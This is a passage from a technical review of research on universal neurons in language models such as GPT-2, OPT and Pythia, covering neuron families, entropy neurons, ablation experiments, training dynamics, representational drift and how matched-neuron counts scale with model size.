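Similar neurons exist in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. OPT's nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, so each neuron is either on or off. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, could therefore apply a stricter test. They required that a group of at most five tokens account for at least 95 percent of a neuron's activations, and that the neuron be on at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens appears. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such neurons, and most of the groups are variants of one word. Because the test counts weak and strong activations equally, a neuron that passes it rarely activates for anything else.

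Voita and colleagues also found that over 80 percent of these neurons write in a direction that points away from the tokens they detect. A neuron for "school", for example, lowers the scores of "school" and its variants and raises those of possible next words such as "district". They interpret this as removing information about the current word once the model no longer needs it. They didn't compare OPT models trained from different seeds.

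Alphabet neurons are a subclass of single-token neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, and some letters had several near-duplicates.

After noticing the comma neuron, they reran the single-token tests with every label shifted by one token and found the previous-token family. These neurons are rarer in the earliest layers, perhaps partly because an attention layer must first bring in information about the preceding token.

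For position neurons, they followed a procedure from Voita and colleagues that measures the mutual information between position and activity. This quantity is zero if a neuron is equally likely to be active at every position, and grows as its activity depends more on position. For OPT, the formula is

I = (1/T) Σ_p [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

where T is the number of positions, f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the average of f_p over all positions. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second has a value of about 0.69. A neuron that is active 60 percent of the time in the first half and 40 percent in the second has a value of only 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05 that Voita and colleagues used. In one layer of the smallest OPT model, they found ten position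 neurons whose ranges together cover the whole text.

Syntax neurons respond to basic grammatical features, including plurals, verb forms and negation. Topic neurons are harder to test for, because no simple rule identifies every token in a passage about Japan or medicine. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's source labels and topics that they extracted statistically and named by hand. They found neurons for medical text, non-English text and places in particular regions, but they say this method leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

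### Neurons that raise or lower a set of tokens

What a neuron responds to and what it does can be quite different. GPT-2 gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If u_t is the output vector for token t, a neuron with activation a and output weights w_out changes that token's logit by approximately

a (u_t · w_out) / s

where s is the scale by which the final normalising step divides the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the product u_t · w_out for every token and applied their tests to these values instead of the activations.

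One neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. If these tokens have a combined probability of 50 percent, raising all their logits by 1 increases it to about 73 percent. The paper calls this a prediction neuron. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of its set of tokens, and GPT-2 medium has suppression neurons for years too. Partition neurons divide most of the vocabulary into two groups. For example, one raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't.

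Prediction and suppression neurons affect a few tokens strongly, so their effects have high kurtosis, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons. Partition neurons affect most tokens, so their effects have high variance. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belong to one of these three types.

The neurons that lower the probability of a year are active much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think they are active when a year is plausible but not certain. If earlier layers raise the probability of a year to 90 percent in contexts where a year follows only 70 percent of the time, lowering the logits of years by about 1.35 would correct this. A neuron that did so would still be active mostly before years, so someone who looked only at its activations might conclude that it raises the probability of a year.

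The researchers also counted prediction and suppression neurons among all neurons, universal or not, in the five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. The pattern is similar in all five models and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This kind of universality doesn't depend on matching individual neurons, because models can have similar proportions of both types at each depth even if few of those neurons have counterparts in other models.

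### Neurons found through their weights

Gurnee and colleagues found two other kinds of neuron without using the activation filter. They found an entropy neuron by ranking neurons by weight norm, and attention-deactivating neurons with a score that combines neuron and attention weights. The paper doesn't report excess correlations for its main examples of either kind, so those examples aren't evidence that the filter finds interpretable neurons.

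**Entropy neurons.** Neuron L23.945 (layer 23, neuron 945) has the 15th-largest weight norm in GPT-2 medium, but its output weights affect all the logits almost equally, so they hardly change the probabilities directly. It acts through the final normalising step, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. A large addition to the stream raises the standard deviation, so everything else in the stream shrinks and the logits move closer together. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halving them gives 51, 31 and 19 percent, which keeps the ranking but makes the distribution more even, as measured by its entropy. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the entropy rose far more than for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Another neuron, L22.2882, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine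 −0.886) and lowers the entropy.

Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses it to regulate confidence. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with two of the same researchers, looked more closely at how such neurons work on ordinary text. The researchers selected six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and replaced each one's activation with its average. This changed the prediction error much less when they also held the normalising scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, so the entropy neurons act largely through normalisation.

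Stolfo and colleagues also explained how a neuron with large weights can have so little direct effect. About a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream barely affect the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. It also matters when a text repeats itself, which usually makes GPT-2 very confident. Limiting the neuron's activation during the repetition cut the entropy by up to 70 percent. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this result by investigating whether entropy neurons help control copying from the context.

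A stronger test is to remove normalisation. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced every normalising step in OpenAI's original GPT-2 models with a linear one and trained the models further to adapt. Replacing the activation of any of the three main entropy neurons with its average increased the prediction error in the original GPT-2 medium, but had no effect in the version without normalisation. In a control model that was trained further but kept normalisation, the effect was smaller than in the original but still present. Removing normalisation also made GPT-2 medium overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

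**Attention-deactivating neurons.** An attention head (one of several units in an attention layer) divides a fixed total of attention among the current and earlier tokens. Heads often direct most of it to the start token, whose contribution in the median head of GPT-2 medium is 19.4 times smaller than that of other tokens, so a head that attends mainly to the start token has little effect. Raising its attention to that token from 50 to 90 percent cuts the contribution of all other tokens to a fifth. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's output weights would increase a head's attention to the start token. They found that neuron L4.3594 can partly switch off one head in the next layer. The neuron had the highest score in its layer for that head, and when they removed its contribution from the head's input, the head attended less to the start token and its output grew.

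### Near-duplicates

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, most visibly among single-token neurons and neurons for the start of a sequence. Gurnee and colleagues ask why a model would use several neurons where one with larger output weights would do. They offer five possible explanations:

1. Weight decay rewards spreading a computation over several neurons.
2. Dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, makes spare copies useful.
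3. Some of the neurons are remnants that were useful earlier in training.
4. The neurons respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones.
5. The neurons compute the same feature with independent errors, so their combined output is more accurate.

Weight decay doesn't always favour copies. Replacing a neuron with two exact copies that each have half its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. This halves the penalty on the output weights but doubles the penalty on the input weights, so the total penalty falls only if the original neuron's squared output norm is more than twice its squared input norm. Dropout is also a weak explanation, as the researchers point out, because these models apply it to the output of the whole layer, not to individual neurons.

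The researchers compared the neurons' weights and found few exact copies, so they favoured the fourth and fifth explanations, which both require the weights to differ. Exact copies would respond to the same rare features and make the same errors, so combining them wouldn't improve accuracy. But if their errors are independent, averaging four neurons halves the typical error.

The comparison is weaker evidence against remnants, because a leftover neuron could have different weights from the one that replaced it. But weight decay should gradually shrink the weights of a neuron that no longer helps, and universal neurons tend to have large weights. The researchers add that similar weights are much more common among universal neurons than among others, so duplication may be rare in the model as a whole. GPT-2 small has more duplication than GPT-2 medium, which might partly explain its higher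 share of universal neurons.

If the fourth explanation is right, some universal neurons are polysemantic. Two neurons for "on" might each respond weakly to unrelated words and still pass the universality test and score well on the label "on". This would weaken the claim that universal neurons are monosemantic, though they would still have one dominant meaning. If the fifth explanation is right, each of the two neurons could respond to a single feature. Comparing weights can't distinguish between these two explanations.

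Duplicates can also make single-neuron ablations misleading, as the journal version warns. If four neurons do the same job, switching off one may change little, even if the job is important. Nandan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by switching off universal neurons as a group.

Gurnee and colleagues discuss 105 start-of-sequence neurons as universal neurons, but they exclude the start token when they calculate correlations. They don't say whether these neurons qualified through their activity on other tokens or the count comes from a different analysis. If all 105 are among the 1,253 universal neurons of GPT-2 medium, they make up about 8 percent of that group.

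### How strong the evidence from inspection is

Gurnee and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 paper that universal neurons "usually have clear interpretations", and in the conclusion they call them "often interpretable". They don't give a percentage in either the preprint or the journal version, or report how many neurons they inspected, how many they couldn't explain, or how many fit one of the families. In the appendix, they plot 80 more neurons from GPT-2 medium: 25 previous-token neurons, 25 syntax neurons and 30 topic neurons. These make up about 6 percent of that model's universal neurons, but the researchers chose them as examples of their families, so they can't show how common such neurons are.

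The paper also has no blind ratings, in which judges assess neurons without knowing which are universal. Without them, people who expect a neuron to have a meaning may accept a loose pattern as one. The automatic tests reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the researchers chose which labels to test and what score was good enough. The tests also cover topics poorly, so they could make universal neurons look less interpretable than they are.

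The larger gap is that Gurnee and colleagues don't report how non-universal neurons score on the tests, though they report statistics such as kurtosis for both groups. The comparison should use non-universal neurons from the same depths as the universal ones. Single-token neurons are concentrated in the first two layers, and many non-universal neurons there might respond to single words too.

Running the same tests on non-universal neurons would be easy but would give a comparison that favours universal ones. The researchers wrote the tests after looking at universal neurons, so the labels suit what those neurons respond to. The score also favours neurons that are strongly active on a few tokens and nearly inactive on the rest, so a neuron could respond most strongly to one clear feature and still score poorly. For example, if a label applies to 1 percent of tokens, a neuron with Gaussian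 activations can't score above about 0.07, even if its strongest activations all fall on those tokens. Setting the negative activations to zero raises the limit only to about 0.15.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* provides some of the missing comparison, but it matches neurons between model families, not between seeds. For language models, it compares the two groups as a whole using vocabulary kurtosis, which doesn't show whether a person would understand what activates a neuron. The researchers call this and their AI ratings of image neurons "proxy evidence" for monosemanticity.

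They also took a random sample of neurons with counterparts in Pythia-6.9B, and some without counterparts from the same layers, and showed the five texts that most activated each one. The neurons with counterparts seemed to respond to coherent concepts, and the others to a variety of unrelated ones. This is closer to the comparison that the 2024 paper lacks, and the result supports the filter. But the sample is small, the paper reports no blind ratings, and the researchers say it isn't standalone evidence.

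## When universal neurons form in training and what removing them does

Gurnee and colleagues compared models only after training had finished. Nandan and colleagues followed the five small Stanford models during training and switched off universal neurons to measure how much the predictions depend on them. Their figures below come from the first version of their paper (July 2025), which uses three checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and scores each pair of models separately. Percentages from different versions of the paper aren't directly comparable, because the versions differ in the number of checkpoints and in whether they average the score over the four comparison models.

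### Growth and persistence

Nandan and colleagues examined the models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of their 400,000 training steps. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold.

| Threshold | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps | First value as a share of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% | 83% |
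| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% | 83% |

At a threshold of 0.5, these percentages correspond to about 1,750, 2,050 and 2,105 neurons. The number grew by about 300 in the second quarter of training and by only 55 in the third. Growth had almost stopped by the last checkpoint, although Nandan and colleagues call it steady.

Most of the universal neurons had therefore formed by 100,000 steps, but the study doesn't show whether they appeared in the first thousand steps or gradually over the first quarter of training. Nandan and colleagues also write that the growth was most notable in deeper layers, but the table they cite gives figures only for whole models.

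They then calculated persistence, the share of neurons universal at one checkpoint that are still universal at a later one. Persistence is over 80 percent, while a neuron picked at random would have only about a 6 percent chance of being universal at the later checkpoint. It is above 90 percent in the last two layers, 10 and 11, and lowest between layers 2 and 5.

Many of the universal neurons could still change between checkpoints. If exactly 80 percent of the 1,750 universal neurons at 100,000 steps remained universal at 200,000, about 350 would have dropped out, and about 650 of the 2,050 at the later checkpoint would be new. Some of those that dropped out probably changed very little. By interpolation from the table, about 18 percent of the universal neurons at 100,000 steps score between 0.5 and 0.525, so a drop of 0.025 in every score would reduce persistence to 82 percent.

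Persistence also doesn't require a neuron to keep its function. A neuron that switched from responding to commas to responding to semicolons would count as persistent if its counterparts in the other models made the same switch. Such coordinated changes seem unlikely, so high persistence is decent indirect evidence that the neurons' functions are stable. Because a neuron keeps its position in the layer throughout a run, one could easily test this directly by correlating its activations at 100,000 steps with its activations at 300,000, but Nandan and colleagues don't report this.

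### Switching neurons off

To measure what universal neurons contribute, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero and compared the model's predictions before and after. They used two measures. One is the change in loss, where the loss is the average of −log p and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distributions. If P(x) is the original probability of token x and Q(x) is its probability after the ablation, the divergence at one position is

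KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

and they averaged this over all positions in the text. The KL divergence can detect changes that the loss misses. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ablation changes these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.09. But if the second token is the correct one, the loss falls by 0.29, as if the damage had improved the model.

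Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially at every checkpoint, while zeroing non-universal neurons changed them very little. The pattern was the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. When the researchers zeroed the neurons of one layer at a time, universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They present the effect sizes only in graphs.

A large effect in the first layer is partly expected, because all the later layers use its output, whereas a neuron in the last layer can affect only the final prediction. The effect also depends on how many universal neurons each layer has, and the researchers don't divide it by that number.

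### The control group

Nandan and colleagues write that they ablated "all non-universal neurons". At 300,000 steps, this would be about 34,800 of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small, or 94 percent. If removing them had a minimal effect, the model could do without almost all of its feed-forward computation, and one could delete about 53 million of its 124 million parameters without retraining. At a threshold of 0.6, the model would work nearly as well with 888 neurons, an average of 74 per layer. That would be a remarkable compression result, but the researchers don't comment on it.

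In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) removed randomly chosen units from the attention layers of two language models, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was the correct next token when they set the units to zero and when they set them to their average value.

| Units removed | OPT, zero | OPT, average | Mistral, zero | Mistral, average |
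|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 55.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 41.8% | 42.4% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 10.8% |

The comparison is rough because these units are not feed-forward neurons, and a random 90 percent includes important units that a more careful selection would keep. Still, removing 94 percent of the neurons from every feed-forward layer with hardly any effect would be very different from any result in this table.

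A more likely explanation is that the control group was smaller than the wording implies, perhaps a random sample the same size as the universal group. The methods section calls the non-universal neurons a "control" but doesn't describe any sampling or give the group's size. An error in the ablation code is also possible. The Stanford models are public, so anyone could settle the question by zeroing every neuron with an excess correlation below 0.5 and measuring the loss.

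If the groups were equal in size, the result would be plausible and still useful, since it would mean that a universal neuron matters more on average than a non-universal one. The comparison should also match the groups by layer, because early neurons affect more of the later computation. Matching them by weight would be informative too, because universal neurons tend to have large weights and the ablation may have measured the importance of large weights rather than universality.

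A few neurons could also account for most of the group's effect. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (2026) reports that masking a small set of critical neurons reduced the scores of models with about 70 billion parameters to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. If GPT-2 has similar neurons and some of them are universal, removing the universal group would badly damage the model even if the group's other two thousand neurons mattered little. Repeating the ablation on random halves of the group would help check this.

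### Zero, the average and duplicates

Pochinkov and colleagues distinguish two ways ablation does damage. It removes the information that a unit carries, and it can push the residual stream to values that later layers rarely receive. Zeroing a normally active neuron does both. Replacing its activation with the average removes the information but keeps the neuron's usual contribution.

The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a neuron's activation a has mean m and standard deviation s. Zeroing the neuron changes the residual stream by −a × w_out, and using the average changes it by −(a − m) × w_out. The average squared size of the change is

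- (s² + m²)‖w_out‖² for zeroing;
- s²‖w_out‖² for the average.

If a neuron has an activation of 6 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.06 and its variance is 0.356. Setting its activation to zero therefore produces an average squared change only 1 percent larger than setting it to the mean. For a neuron that is always active, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared change from zeroing is 17 times that from setting it to the mean.

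Most universal neurons are rarely active, so zeroing them should do little damage beyond removing their information. Few frequently active neurons are universal, so zeroing should exaggerate the control group's importance rather than the universal group's. This makes the control group's small effect even harder to explain if that group contained 34,800 neurons, and it strengthens the case that universal neurons matter more if the groups were equal in size.

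In the attention layers, it made little difference whether activations were replaced with zero or with their average (see the table), because most units there have an average near zero. Replacing activations with values from unrelated input did much more harm. With half the units replaced this way, OPT's accuracy fell to between 26 and 30 percent.

Neurons that do the same job as each other bias the comparison the other way. Zeroing all the universal neurons leaves no universal copies to take over, but zeroing a random sample of 2,105 non-universal neurons would remove only about 6 percent of them. If four non-universal neurons did the same job and any one was enough, the sample would include all four about once in 75,000 draws. A control of equal size could therefore make non-universal neurons look less important than they are. One remedy would be to remove increasingly large random shares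 of them and measure how quickly the predictions deteriorate.

### Do the predictions of different seeds converge?

Universal neurons became slightly more common between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, so the neurons of separate runs grew slightly more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, asked whether the predictions of separate runs also grow more alike. They computed the average KL divergence between the predictions of different seeds on 4,662 tokens from the Pile, using five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. Their checkpoints are close together early in training, starting at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

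They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give every token roughly the same probability, so they differ little.
2. From step 16 to 256, they quickly become more similar as they learn how common each token is, regardless of context.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they quickly become less similar as they start to use context.
4. After that, they slowly become more similar again.

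The loss falls almost continuously through all four phases, so in the third phase the models improve while their predictions become less alike. For example, suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next. Two models that each give a probability of 0.25 to "cat", "dog" and each of two wrong words have a divergence of 0 from each other and 0.69 from the truth. Later, one gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", and the other gives the reverse. Each model's divergence from the truth has fallen to 0.09, but their divergence from each other has risen to 0.34.

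Larger models reconverge faster in the fourth phase. The smallest hardly reconverge and end training about as far apart as they began. Within the average, predictions of frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" or "of", become similar across seeds, while predictions of rare tokens end up less similar than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rise in learning rate during the early steps may influence the timing of the phases.

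The slow growth in universal neurons fits the slow reconvergence, but the two results come from different models, and nobody seems to have measured both in the same runs. Models can also make similar predictions without having similar neurons. The phases suggest looking for the formation of universal neurons early in training, because the largest changes in the Pythia models happen within about 2,000 steps, long before the first checkpoint that Nandan and colleagues examined. The early PolyPythias checkpoints are available, so one could compute excess correlations at each of them and see whether neurons for common words are the first to have counterparts in other runs.

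### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

A model's predictions can also stay the same within a single training run while the neurons behind them change. Neuroscientists call this representational drift when it happens in animals. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) looked for it in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training.

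Wilam studied 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for" and the built-in function "len", and measured, for each, how much more strongly every neuron responds when the token is used as that element than when it appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. The 5 percent of neurons with the largest difference, 7,373 of 147,456, are the element's "carriers". At the same checkpoint, two separately generated sets of prompts gave carrier sets that overlapped by 84 percent, so only changes larger than 16 percent count as drift.

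Three things followed different schedules:

- **Behaviour.** For 16 elements, the grammar often determines what must come next, such as a colon after the opening of a loop. The loss at these positions stopped falling within the first 4 percent of training.
- **Reliance.** Removing the current carriers raised this loss by more than removing a random set of the same size did. The median difference was 0.06 at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. A difference of 0.40 means that the probability of the correct token falls by a further third.
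- **Membership.** The carrier sets of all 169 elements were still changing at the last checkpoint, though more slowly than at the start.

Only 14 percent of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training, and by then Wilam couldn't distinguish the effect of removing the old sets from the effect of removing random ones. But 57 percent of the neurons that left a set returned at some later checkpoint, compared with 17 percent of similar neurons outside the set. Wilam thinks that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and that the model keeps switching among them during training.

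Wilam argues that this turnover doesn't conflict with the high persistence in GPT-2 because the two results concern different things. A universal neuron has to match neurons in other models closely, while a carrier only has to be among the 7,373 strongest responders to one element. Many carriers probably respond to it only moderately, and about a third of the turnover comes from neurons that barely cross the 5 percent cutoff. However, the sets changed at a similar relative rate when Wilam kept only the top 1 percent.

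Other work suggests that a small core can stay stable amid wider change. Wilam describes a 2026 study by Yao and others on how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. Accuracy settled by step 2,000, about when the predictions of different seeds begin to reconverge. The attention heads involved kept changing after that, while the number of neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then persisted. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) similarly reports that the number of components behind an algorithm can fluctuate considerably during training while the algorithm stays the same.

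Drift might also help explain why so few neurons match across seeds. If one run can replace most of the neurons for a task without any change in behaviour, there is little reason to expect two runs to end up with the same ones. One could test this in GPT-2 by computing excess correlations between model a at 100,000 steps and at 400,000 steps. If a neuron has no counterpart even in the later checkpoint, its low score across seeds would be at least partly due to drift. Wilam's evidence comes from a single run of a model with gated neurons, trained mostly on code at a constant learning rate, so GPT-2 may drift less.

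## How the share of universal neurons changes with model size

The share of universal neurons differs greatly between models. In GPT-2 small, it rises only slowly after the first quarter of training, and this change is much smaller than the differences between models. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small but fewer universal ones, 1,253 (1.27 percent) compared with about 1,530 (4.16 percent). Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become less numerous as models grow, citing a 2023 study by Bills and others, which found that larger models have fewer neurons with good explanations in plain language. They left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds.

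### Why size can't be the whole explanation

Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons and layers as GPT-2 small, but only 1.26 percent of its neurons (about 465) are universal. Size can't explain this difference, and the two models differ in several other ways.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Universal share | 4.16% | 1.27% | 1.26% |
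| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Position encoding | Vector added to the residual stream | Vector added to the residual stream | Rotation inside the attention layers |
| Longest text, in tokens | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Input and output vocabulary matrices | Shared | Shared | Separate |

Position encoding is a plausible cause. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, where neurons can access it directly, and position neurons are one of the universal families. Pythia instead encodes position by rotating part of each query and key vector in its attention heads, so its neurons can get position information only through attention. This might give Pythia fewer universal position neurons.

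Position encoding alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-2 medium encodes position in the same way as GPT-2 small, yet its universal share is as low as Pythia's. The same is true of the training text, dropout and every other setting in the table, so no single row explains all three shares. Perhaps size and training setup both matter, and each happens to reduce the share by a factor of 3.3. A simpler explanation would be that the GPT-2 small runs are unusual in some way, but three models are too few to tell.

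### Matching neurons that choose each other

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, published in June 2026, covers a much wider range of sizes. It counts Rosetta neurons, which it finds by mutual nearest-neighbour matching:

1. Run models A and B on the same text, about 10 million tokens from the Pile.
2. For each neuron in A, find the neuron in B with the highest Pearson correlation, and do the same in the other direction.
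3. Keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match.

For example, neuron 1 in model A might correlate best with neuron 7 in model B, at 0.6. If neuron 7 correlates best with neuron 2 in model A, at 0.8, neuron 1 has no match. Neurons 2 and 7 form a pair if neuron 2 also correlates best with neuron 7. The method requires no minimum correlation and subtracts no baseline.

The researchers compared models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B. The models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and have roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For each combination of families, the number of matches R follows a power law in the number of neurons N:

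R = cN^α

Here c is a constant that depends on the families, and the exponent α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α were 1, the number of matches would grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Because α is less than 1, the number of matches still grows, but their share of all neurons falls as N^(α−1).

If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches (10^0.6), and the share falls to about 40 percent of its previous value. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have 2,672 matches, or 7.2 percent of each model's neurons. Models with ten times as many neurons would have about 10,600 matches, or 2.9 percent. Over the study's full fiftyfold range in neuron count, the number of matches would grow about tenfold and the share would fall to about a fifth of its initial value.

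The power law fits with an R² of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is stronger evidence for Pythia and OPT, which the researchers compared at six sizes, than for Pythia and GPT-2, which they compared at only three. The trend also held when they kept only neurons with counterparts in two other families.

Larger models have more candidates for every match, which could by itself produce more pairs. To check this, the researchers applied the same procedure to untrained networks and found few matches and no consistent growth with size. The shuffling test left only about 20 to 100 matches, and that number didn't grow consistently with size either. The growth therefore depends on what the networks learn and on how they respond to the same text.

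Image models gave similar exponents from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, except for DINOv3, whose matches didn't grow steadily with size. DINOv3's training pushes some internal representations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how its neurons organise features.

### The same trend between seeds

Model families differ in data, design and training, and these differences might vary with size. The researchers therefore also matched two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, all with the same training setup and about 300 billion training tokens. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

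| Model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after 1,000 steps | Matches after 143,000 steps | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

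The final counts have an exponent of 0.68, which is within the range for different families. The falling share is therefore not just a result of comparing different families or training larger models on more text.

Two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds have 3,156 matches, while Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have 2,672. Changing the model family as well as the seed reduces the number of matches by 15 percent. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' assumption that a new seed is a smaller change than a new design or dataset, but the difference is surprisingly small.

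The trend with size takes time to appear. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-160M has about 1.6 times as many matches as at the end of training, and Pythia-410M has about 1.9 times as many. The exponent at that point is 1.11, so the share rises with size. By step 25,000 the exponent has settled at about 0.69, so the share falls with size. The early peak in matches coincides with a peak in agreement on multiple-choice questions between models trained from different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It reached about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. They suspect that the models agreed early on because they all gave the same wrong default answers. If so, the extra neuron matches might also reflect simple behaviors that the models later lose,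 but neither paper tests this.

### Features competing for neurons

To explain the power law, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* treats training as a competition between features for a limited number of neurons. Each feature has an isolation score s. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else. If two models isolate a feature equally well and their interference is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is

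ρ = s / (1 + s)

Scores of 1, 3 and 9 give correlations of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A feature counts as shared if its score exceeds a fixed threshold in both models.

The theory makes three assumptions:

- There are more features than neurons, and the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.
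- Isolating a feature is worth its importance times log(1 + s). Making a blurred feature clearer therefore helps more than polishing one that is already clear.
- The scores of all features add up to at most κN, where κ is a constant. A network with twice as many neurons can afford twice as much isolation in total.

In the best allocation, a little extra isolation is equally valuable for every feature that gets any. If it were worth more for one feature than for another, the network could gain by shifting some across. Since the value of extra isolation is proportional to r^(−β) / (1 + s), this condition gives

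s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀. Features ranked below the cutoff get no isolation, so the network can represent them only by spreading them over many neurons.

The cutoff follows from the limit on total isolation. If β is 2 and κ is 1, treating rank as continuous gives r₀ = 1 + √N. If a shared feature needs a correlation of at least 0.75, and therefore a score of at least 3, the shared features are those ranked up to r₀/2.

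| Neurons | Cutoff rank r₀ | Shared features | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | about 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | about 500 | 0.05% |

A hundred times as many neurons gives ten times as many shared features, so the exponent is 0.5. In general the exponent is 1/β, so the observed range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to β from 2 down to about 1.4. Raising the threshold lowers the number of shared features but doesn't change the exponent. Relaxing the matching rule to accept pairs among each other's top few matches gave similar exponents, which is consistent with this.

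The power law is only weak evidence for this explanation because the researchers didn't measure β separately, and a suitable β can give any positive exponent below 1. They also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the expected exponents, but they had built the theory's isolation scores into the simulation. The simulation therefore shows that mutual matching can detect such a pattern, but it doesn't test whether training produces one.

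The theory also claims that the features with their own neurons should be the important ones, which is easier to test. When the researchers zeroed the 2,672 Rosetta neurons that Pythia-160M shares with GPT-2 small, the model's predictions became much worse. As a control, they removed five random sets of other neurons, each matching the Rosetta set's number of neurons in every layer, and found that the Rosetta neurons were disproportionately important. This control avoids the uncertainty about group size in the ablation by Nandan and colleagues, but it doesn't match the groups by weight, and the test covers only one model size.

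### Shared neurons become more selective

The theory also predicts that the two groups of neurons become more different as models grow. In the example with β = 2, increasing the number of neurons from 10,000 to a million raises the average isolation score of the shared features about tenfold. The isolation left for the other features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The researchers call this the "Neuron Polarization Effect".

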